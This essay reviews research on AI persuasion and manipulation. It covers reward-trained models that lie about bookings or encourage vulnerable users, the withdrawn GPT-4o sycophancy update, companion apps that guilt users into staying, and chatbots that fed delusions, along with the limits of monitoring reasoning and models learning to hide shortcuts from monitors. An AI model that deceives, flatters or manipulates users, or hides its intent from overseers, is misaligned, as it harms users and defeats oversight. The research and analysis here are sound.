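Both partners had an agenda, so having one can't explain the AI's lead. The AI may have carried out its agenda better, but the two partners also recommended different apps, which could also explain the lead. The experiment didn't include an AI without an agenda, so it doesn't show how much the agenda contributed. It does show that a person or organisation can supply a week-long plan and leave the model to handle the conversation. Neither partner had to compete for attention, because participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each.

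### Persuasion outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that elections haven't shown the effects one might expect if chatbots were so persuasive. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign had chatbots text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations rated above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

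The advertisements are a poor test, because watching one isn't like having a conversation, and a party can lose ground even if its advertisements help. The text messages come closer to the experiments. If everyone who replied had moved by 12 points, about as much as people do in the most successful experiments, the average change among all targeted voters would have been only 0.017 × 12, or 0.2 points. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise this to 0.4, while getting one voter in ten to reply would raise it to 1.2.

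The cost of reaching people also limits AI's advantage in persuasion. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign therefore saves only a quarter to a half of its money, even though the arguments cost almost nothing to produce. Waiting for people to raise politics themselves doesn't help much either, because they rarely do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* quotes Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

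Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings ...*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's. But Linch points out that experiments may understate what models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can try.

Researchers in Zurich ignored such limits when they secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its persuasion tests. By Linch's account, the model ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users, compared with about the 78th in OpenAI's tests, where paid raters judged its arguments. The accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor.

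This was manipulation of people in their ordinary lives, again without built-in reasoning. People post on that forum because they want others to argue with them, so it also supports the idea that attention is the main obstacle.

The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence against covert persuasion, because covert persuasion succeeds partly by going unnoticed. The eight-week effect was equivalent to a shift of about one percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, but a real shift of that size could decide a close election and would be hard to detect in the results.

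Lack of attention is a simpler explanation for the gap than lack of long-range planning, because the same kinds of model persuade well when researchers pay people to talk and achieve little when most people don't reply. But getting attention can require planning. A friend may wait weeks for the right moment to raise a subject, and a chatbot that could do the same might get more people to listen. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot already had regular users and lacked only conversations about the right subject, which planning might have helped it start. Testing this would require two chatbots with the same memory and covert goal, only one of which plans across sessions.

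A chatbot could also gain influence over time without such a plan. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum post, argues that persuasion is limited by how much time people spend in personal interaction, and that friends and partners probably influence us much more than brief contact with strangers. If so, even AIs without exceptional skill could have a large effect on people who choose to spend a lot of time with them, as some users of companion apps already do.

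## Manipulation that emerges from training and in deployed chatbots

In most experiments so far, someone told the chatbot to persuade people. A chatbot might also learn to manipulate users without being told to, because its training rewarded replies that people liked. In that case, neither the developers nor the model would need to have planned it.

### How approval can reward manipulation

Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings to train the next version of the model. A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased the user, but not why. Training on it makes similar replies more likely whether the user received good advice, enjoyed flattery, or believed a lie.

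An invented example shows how this could lead a model to single out vulnerable people. Suppose users ask a chatbot about something harmful they want to do, and 2% of them are vulnerable. Among ordinary users, 80% give a thumbs-up to honest advice and 20% give one to encouragement. Among vulnerable users, these percentages are reversed.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 78.8% |
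| Encourages everyone | 21.2% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 80.0% |

Treating the two groups differently gains only 1.2 points over honesty, so a developer watching the average might not notice the change. But a model that can tell the groups apart loses no approval by treating them differently. It also does not have to consider how anyone will react, because it can follow a strategy it learned beforehand.

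### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this pattern. They started with a small Llama 3 model that behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

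- In therapy conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through, or tried to put them off the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

Nobody told the model to manipulate users, but the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to get high ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training on such ratings can produce manipulation. It does not measure how often real users give them.

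In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable, with descriptions implying that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

This could have happened without a plan, since a learned link between certain cues and certain replies would produce the same result. The training also did little to reward planning far ahead, because conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further.

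In one attempt to fix the problem, another model removed harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them instead. Training produced this behavior by trying variations and reinforcing those that still earned approval, though we might suspect a person who did the same of looking for a way around the rule.

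### Reasoning that justifies what training rewarded

The models learned all this without writing out any reasoning during training. After training, Williams and colleagues gave a therapy model trained with 10% vulnerable users a private space to reason before replying.

The reasoning almost never led the model to reject the harmful advice. It usually presented the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The model also often wrote that it would manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit, but it rarely stated an openly harmful aim.

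A plan to manipulate did sometimes appear in writing, but the model had learned to manipulate without writing one. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people construct justifications for what they already want to do. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its reply, so it can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone. A monitor reading this reasoning would have caught some cases, but in others the reasoning read like that of a therapist concerned for a client.

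In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, reinforcing both the winning messages and the written reasoning behind them. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in nine out of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The training may have taught the models to plan deceptions, or only to write more deceptive messages. The rates of harmful content don't show which.

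### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a Llama 3 model partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users give its chatbot's replies. In a live test, the version trained most heavily on these reactions received 28% more hearts than the ordinary version, but hearts remained rare, at a little over one per thousand replies. Its replies became more cheerful, and it scored 16% lower on Meta's measure of helpfulness. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

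The model also started saying goodbye for no reason, in one example when a user had just greeted it. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. A persuader who planned how to win affection would be unlikely to respond to a greeting this way. The model had evidently learned to say things that tended to receive hearts, whether or not they made sense in the conversation. This shows that training on approval can change how a chatbot treats people in ways that nobody planned, although the behaviour itself isn't manipulation.

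Developers can also train chatbots more directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of such training for a chat model with millions of users across Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

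The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company also said that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI hasn't reported how much each change contributed.

User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns.

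Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this result. The company's published rules for its models discourage flattery, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against its stated approach. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users saw ChatGPT's flattery as a deliberate way to keep people engaged. OpenAI has an obvious interest in calling the flattery a mistake, but the quick withdrawal makes that account more plausible.

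GPT-4o has no built-in reasoning, so a monitor would have had no written plan to find, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention one. It is less clear whether the update manipulated people. Flattery can exploit someone's wish for approval, and a chatbot that gets them to do something rash by exploiting that wish has manipulated them. But OpenAI described the replies without measuring how they affected what people did.

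### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times on each app and checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as telling users they were leaving too soon or implying the companion would suffer without them.

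"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" found manipulation in 59% of replies to users' goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It found none on the sixth app, Flourish. The often-quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

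| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wished them a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Said it wanted to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretended to grab their arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complained that it hadn't had an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Said they were leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Said it existed only for them | 42 | 0.9 |

The researchers had taken these lines from the apps, and everyone in a group received the same line whatever they had been talking about, so the tactic works without planning during the conversation. But even the most effective line kept people for only about a minute and a half, and three-quarters of those whose further messages the researchers examined said again that they were leaving. Curiosity seems to explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. The other lines annoyed some people into writing more, and many replied just to be polite.

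It is less clear why the apps produce such replies. The audit recorded only what the companions said, so it doesn't show whether they reasoned first or had a plan. De Freitas and colleagues suspect deliberate design, partly because Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, behaved so differently. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companion platforms are developing ways to make money from users' interactions, which gives them a motive. But the replies could also come from training for engagement or from imitating fiction. The researchers talked to popular characters on three of the apps, and a model playing a jealous lover may cling to the user because jealous lovers in fiction behave that way.

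### Conversations that fed delusions

The most serious cases involve people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 such people. Some believed the chatbot was conscious, and others believed they had made discoveries such as faster-than-light travel. One of the 19 died by suicide.

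The chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance in 37.5% of messages, and implied that they themselves were conscious in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Someone designing a chatbot to hold people's attention might choose these tactics. The correlation doesn't show that affection kept people talking, because people who are absorbed in a conversation may both say affectionate things and stay longer.

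When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which replies without built-in reasoning. They analysed only what the chatbots said, so a hidden plan wouldn't show up in their results.

A second analysis suggests how a chatbot could keep up a delusion for a long time without a plan. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same logs and had a language model mark every message that endorsed a delusion. They estimated how much each marked message raised the odds that later messages would also endorse a delusion. In their statistical model, this influence shrinks by a constant proportion each turn, so it has a half-life.

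| Influence | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.5 | 3.0 times |
| User on themselves | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 times |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times |

A user's message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded quickly. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the most lasting influence on it. This is easy to explain without a plan, because a language model continues the text it is given. If that text already contains several claims that the chatbot is awakening, another such claim is a natural continuation. Each reply can follow from the earlier ones in this way, and together they may look like a weeks-long campaign.

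The statistics don't rule out a plan, since a chatbot pursuing one would also be consistent with itself. They also don't prove that the chatbot influenced the user. Mehta and colleagues found that their model predicted users' messages better when it included such an influence, but something outside the conversation could have affected both the user and the chatbot.

### Newer models in the same conversations

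*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) tested whether newer models would behave differently. Each model received part of a real chat log, ending with a user message, and wrote the next reply. In the passages chosen to test for delusional content, such as a chatbot endorsing the user's delusion or claiming to be conscious, 86% of the original replies contained such content, compared with 16% of GPT-5.4's replies.

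More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content 2.6 points less often with high reasoning than at its default setting, but the true difference could be between 5.5 points less and 0.4 points more. Results for a large Qwen model were similarly mixed. This comes closer than most evidence to testing whether such behaviour depends on written reasoning, although it measures what the models wrote, not how it affected people.

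In its visible reasoning, Qwen often justified harmful replies as creative writing or role-play. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be conscious in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the story. That is a justification for the reply, like those Williams and colleagues found, not a plan for influencing the user. A monitor looking for manipulative strategies might well not have flagged it.

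Logs like these can't show how common such harm is, because people shared them after something had gone wrong. Nor can they show whether someone would have developed a delusion anyway, and there is no comparison group of people who had similar conversations and were fine. The logs may also be missing much of what shaped the replies, such as hidden instructions and stored memories. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the selected passages, only 50% of its replies contained delusional content. Some drop was inevitable because they had picked the passages for their harmful replies, but missing context may also have contributed.

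### Profiles written in advance on Reddit

In the University of Zurich's experiment on ChangeMyView, by contrast, people planned the persuasion and built software to carry it out. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary, describes one version in which a language model read the last 100 posts and comments by the person it was going to answer and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then drafted 16 replies using this profile. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament, and the system posted the winner to the forum after a delay that made it look human.

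A generic version skipped the profile but kept the 16 drafts and the tournament. A third used a model that the researchers had trained on comments that had previously changed someone's mind. Members of the forum award a symbol called a delta when a comment changes their view, so the researchers could count successes:

| Version | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| With a personal profile | 18.0% |
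| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% |

The profile added 1.2 points. If the three versions had about equal numbers of comments, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points worse to 9 points better, so the experiment can't show whether profiling helped. It does show that AI comments could succeed without a profile, though the 16 drafts and the tournament, which every version used, may have helped.

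The comparison with human comments is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half because they later disappeared from the forum.

The strategy was in the researchers' code, so a monitor with access to that code could have read the profile and seen which draft won. It would have learned much less from the models' own reasoning, because the main models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1) do not reason by default before replying.

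The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked each comment for harmful content. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers defended the secrecy as necessary for a realistic test of an important risk. This defence is partly reasonable, because people who know they are in an experiment may respond differently. But the comments also included invented personal histories, which deceived people about more than the use of AI. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results.

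### Does manipulation need intent?

One could object that these systems, apart from the Reddit accounts, may not have manipulated anyone. In ordinary speech, a manipulator wants something, and a model that has learned to produce agreeable text may not want anything. Sunny weather can put shoppers in the mood to spend, but we don't say it manipulates them. Calling a chatbot manipulative may also shift blame from its developer to the software.

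The usual reply is that the harm and the mechanism are the same with or without intent. In either case, a false claim that a flight is booked deceives the traveller who believes it and leaves them stranded. The weather is also a poor comparison, because training selects replies for their effect on users, whereas nothing selected the weather for its effect on shoppers. Orchids whose flowers resemble female bees are a better comparison. The flowers evolved this shape because it fooled male bees into carrying pollen, even though orchids intend nothing.

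This reply is convincing about what counts as manipulation, and it agrees with the definition used here, which depends on how the influence works. Intent still matters for deciding who is responsible. In Marcia Baron's view, a manipulator may be merely reckless about the means. That could apply to a developer that knows its training rewards deception and continues anyway, even if the model has no aims.

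Knowing whether a model is pursuing an aim also helps predict what it will do next, since a model with an aim may switch tactics as soon as one fails. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned its second tactic in training, so we can't tell whether it could have switched without that training. To find out, researchers could block a model's usual tactic mid-conversation and see whether it comes up with another that its training never rewarded.

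## Listener models and planning inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's hidden activations can also look for a plan inside the network. They can record the activations as the model reads and writes, or alter them and see whether the reply changes. This is especially useful for a model that writes no reasoning, because it may still represent its listener or look ahead.

### Reading a chatbot's estimate of its user

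A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To build one that detects older users, for example, they record the network's activations during conversations with users whose ages they know. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for older users and low for everyone else. If the probe also sorts new conversations correctly, the activations contain information about age.

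Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for a Llama 2 chat model, which is now several generations old. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, level of education or social class. At each layer of the network, its activity at one token is a list of 5,120 numbers, *x*. The probe computes

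σ(θ · *x*)

where θ is the list of weights and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The best probes identified these traits in new conversations 94 to 98% of the time. Real users would probably be harder to classify, because the instructions for writing the conversations asked for the trait to show.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. If a user mentions a pension, the activations will carry traces of that word, and a probe can learn to estimate the user's age from them even if the network never does. Chen and colleagues' method could also have produced some of the information their probes found. Before reading the activations, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, "I think the age of this user is", which prompts the network to work out the age.

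Earlier research had found that the weights that read a trait best aren't always the best for changing a model's behaviour. The researchers therefore trained a second set of probes for changing replies, using the end of the user's last message without the added sentence. To test whether the information affected the model's answers, they used each probe's weights to push the activations in opposite directions while the model answered 30 questions per trait. They then asked GPT-4 to match each pair of answers to the right types of user, a task where guessing would be correct half the time.

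| Trait | Reads the trait, with added sentence | Reads the trait, without it | Changes replies, with added sentence | Changes replies, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Social class | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The probes that were slightly less accurate at reading traits were better at changing replies, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model relies on.

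Some of the changes went beyond tone. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. Nobody had told it to mislead poorer users, and it wrote no reasoning about what they could afford. If a real user had booked a slower flight because of that claim, the model would have deceived them without any visible plan.

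Strongly altering the activations may work much like adding "this user is poor" to the prompt. The experiment shows that the model can act on such an estimate, but the estimate may be too weak to matter in ordinary conversation. Knowing someone's age or class is also very different from knowing what they believe and want, which a persuader in MindGames needs to find out.

### Tracking persuasion turn by turn

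In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained some probes to detect whether the listener had been persuaded, some to estimate the listener's personality, and one to identify whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. Each probe needed only about 100 example conversations per category, all written by GPT-4o. They then ran the probes after each turn of two sets of conversations, one in which people asked other people to donate to charity and one in which GPT models tried to persuade each other.

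The persuasion probe was most accurate around the middle of the human conversations and in the last turn or two of the artificial ones. Listeners usually announced their decision at those points, so the probe seems mainly to have detected decisions that were already in the text, whereas a persuader who plans has to predict them.

Some of the probes' mistakes suggest that they were partly detecting friendliness. In one conversation, the estimated chance of persuasion dropped when the listener refused to donate, then rose again when the two people wished each other a nice day. In another, a clarifying question lowered the listener's estimated agreeableness.

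The activations came from a small Llama 3.2 model that only read the transcripts. In the charity conversations, the persuaders were people, so there was no persuading network to examine. The study shows that a network reading a conversation can represent how the persuasion is going, but not that a chatbot does this while persuading someone or that it uses the information. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect probes to be most useful on the persuading model itself. Researchers could then change a chatbot's estimate of whether the listener is being persuaded and see whether the chatbot changes its argument.

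### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence that a model plans ahead without writing out a plan comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers broke Claude's activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Claude evidently used these features to choose the last word of the line, and it chose the earlier words to fit.

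*What's the plan?* found similar behaviour in many other models using a simpler method. For example, adding a single set of numbers to the activations at the end of the first line could change the rhyme to one in "-ight". The same method could change the answer a model was about to give to a question.

Claude had more than one possible ending available and wrote towards one of them, which is part of deliberative planning. But the rhyme was only seven words away, and Claude wrote all seven itself. When a chatbot asks a question so that it can use the answer later, its plan has to allow for what the other person might say.

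A similar experiment could test for that sort of plan. Suppose a chatbot asks the warehouse worker why he enrolled. Researchers could check whether features for a later argument, such as one about escaping night shifts, are active before he answers. If suppressing them made the chatbot less likely to ask, that would be good evidence that it asked in order to use the answer. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Without it, we can't tell a planned question from a habitual one, because the network can respond to an answer in the transcript without having kept any plan.

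### How much a network can work out before it writes

Even a network that plans internally can take only a limited number of sequential steps before each token. A standard language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below, and it runs through the stack once per token. The network can also use what it computed at earlier tokens, but only layers above the ones that produced those results can use them. To send a conclusion from the top of the stack back to the bottom for more work, the model has to write a token and read it back in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits.

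Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how long the chain of computation between one readable token and the next can be. They counted steps that combine no more than two numbers. Adding eight numbers takes three such steps, because a network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two. For the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, the chain has at most

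11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. That comes to 11,522 steps for a text of about 1,000 tokens and 11,662 for one of about 131,000. A longer conversation gives the network more information, but hardly any more steps in which to think about it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this limit to planning. In some planning problems, each choice changes the situation in which the planner makes the next one. If widely believed mathematical conjectures hold, no network that takes only a few steps in sequence can solve all such problems, however many calculations it does in parallel. They infer that a model would struggle to do a lot of planning before producing a single token.

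Planning a conversation involves looking ahead through possible moves and responses. If the persuader has three possible moves on each turn and the listener has two possible responses, there are six ways one turn can go, 36 ways two turns can go, and 46,656 ways six turns can go. A network could compare many of these in parallel, but the value of asking a question depends on the best argument that could follow it, and the value of that argument may depend on later turns.

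A few thousand steps should easily be enough to look two turns ahead in the tram example, but might not be enough to plan a long conversation in detail. The limit matters much less for a strategy the model learned in training, because using the strategy takes few steps however much thought went into devising it.

A chatbot that writes no separate reasoning can still do some deliberation in its reply, because each token gives the network another pass through its layers. A 300-word message is about 400 tokens. If the chatbot starts by telling the worker that he sounds tired rather than bored, it can build the rest of the message on that judgement. But this deliberation also has to make sense as part of the message. A chatbot could hardly compare ways of exploiting someone's fears in a message to that person without revealing what it was doing.

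### Designs that allow more unwritten thought

How much a model can do without writing anything depends on how developers build the network. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, explains that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends activity through the same group of layers several times before producing a token. This saves computing power but also lets the model do more before each token.

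OpenAI says it limited the use of loops in Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even so, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head" (Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). If Greenblatt is right, Astra could probably choose easily between a few arguments without writing anything, though its maths performance doesn't show that it does this when it persuades.

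Other designs could allow much longer unwritten chains of steps. Some experimental models feed their internal states back in as input instead of writing tokens. If such a model did this 1,000 times, and each pass allowed 10,000 steps, its unwritten chain could be 10 million steps long. Sheffield and colleagues, using slightly different counting rules from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, found no more than 17,000 steps in any open model that reasons in text.

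The length of a model's chain sometimes depends on whether people can understand its intermediate results. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a stretch of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculated that the model's chain could be up to 28.6 times as long as a comparable standard model's if people can't read the intermediate results, but only 1.1 times as long if they can.

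Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary written reasoning as readable even if training has made it garbled, so that developers can calculate the figure before training begins. A low figure therefore means that long chains of thought have to pass through text, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow them.

### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

Reasoning can also be readable and still misdescribe how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared what Claude wrote with its internal activity. To add 36 and 59, Claude worked out the rough size of the total and its last digit separately, then combined them. But it had learned to explain addition differently from how it did it, so when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

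In another test, a user suggested an answer to a problem that was too hard for Claude to calculate. Claude wrote out steps leading to that answer. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate result that would produce the user's number. The therapy model that justified its harmful advice may have similarly started from the reply that training had rewarded and written reasons to fit.

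METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, notes in discussing research by Google DeepMind that a model's written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Persuasion often doesn't seem to need it. A chatbot that persuades people with many facts, or with a familiar lie, has little to work out in advance. It could leave the real basis of its reply out of its written reasoning, or give a respectable reason instead, and be just as persuasive.

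### Penalising what a model writes

Training can make written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google meant to discourage shortcuts, but the penalty mainly changed what the model wrote about them.

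Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's full safety report. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

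The reasoning was still useful at the end, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and taking shortcuts isn't the same as manipulating people. But if a developer penalised a model for writing about deceiving users, the model might likewise stop mentioning deception without deceiving people any less.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It warns that people might see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it hadn't meant to. The same problem affects research on whether manipulation requires planning. If a model manipulates someone, the absence of a plan in its reasoning is only weak evidence that it had none, unless we know how the developer trained the reasoning.

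### The case for supervising reasoning

Despite these problems, a model's reasoning can reveal things that its replies don't. Suppose a chatbot selling loans says only true things but leaves out a fee, and its reply looks like an ordinary short answer. If the model wrote in its reasoning that mentioning the fee would put the customer off, a monitor can tell that the omission was deliberate. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning on coding tasks could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a more capable model, in this way, so the monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it checks.

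Developers could also grade a persuader's reasoning during training, as well as the result. A persuader rewarded only for changing minds will learn whatever changes minds, including deception. If developers also reward its reasoning steps, it might learn to check that a claim is true before considering whether it will persuade. *CoT Monitoring* offers some support for this, since including a monitor's verdict in the reward made models more capable and better behaved when the training pressure was light.

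Models under stronger pressure learned to hide their intent. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should therefore never train on the reasoning they use to catch misbehaviour. That rule gives up any benefit light pressure might have, but it is sensible as long as developers can't reliably tell when the pressure has become too strong. Developers who follow it can still read the reasoning and, when they find a plan to deceive someone, change whatever in the training rewarded deception.

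### Checks that don't need a written plan

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's reasoning as harder to monitor than its predecessor's and stresses the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Pachocki told reporters that monitoring the network's internal activity was one option (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

Probes can do this with little extra computation, because the network has to compute the activations anyway. But training a probe for manipulation would require good examples, and people often disagree about what counts as manipulation. Even for the simpler task of labelling appeals to logic, emotion or credibility, Jaipersaud and colleagues found only modest agreement between GPT-4 and a human. A probe might also label warmth as manipulation, just as it might label a polite goodbye as agreement.

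Overseers can also examine the replies. Fact-checking can catch a false claim whether or not the model planned it. An auditor can test whether a chatbot treats some people worse than others by asking the same question while changing only the details about the user. This might have exposed the missing flights to Hawaii, or the therapy model that encouraged only its vulnerable users. Chen and colleagues let users run a similar check with a dashboard that showed the chatbot's estimates of their traits and let them change those estimates. Nineteen people tried it, and it helped them spot biased replies.

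The most direct check is to measure the effect on people. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, includes a separate assessment of harmful manipulation, with tests by outside organisations. An experiment with a control group can detect a chatbot's influence regardless of how the chatbot produced it. But good advice also changes people's minds, so researchers still have to examine the replies to tell whether the influence was manipulative.

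Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot made 2% of its users 20 percentage points more likely to do something dangerous and didn't affect anyone else, the overall rate would rise by only 0.4 points. Researchers would need to study vulnerable users separately, which is hard to do ethically if they expect the chatbot to harm those users.

Some of the evidence is in the developer's records. The ratings used in training can show whether deceptive replies were rated well, and the prompt can show whether someone asked for deception. As with the Reddit accounts, the code can also show whether the system chose among several drafts before replying.
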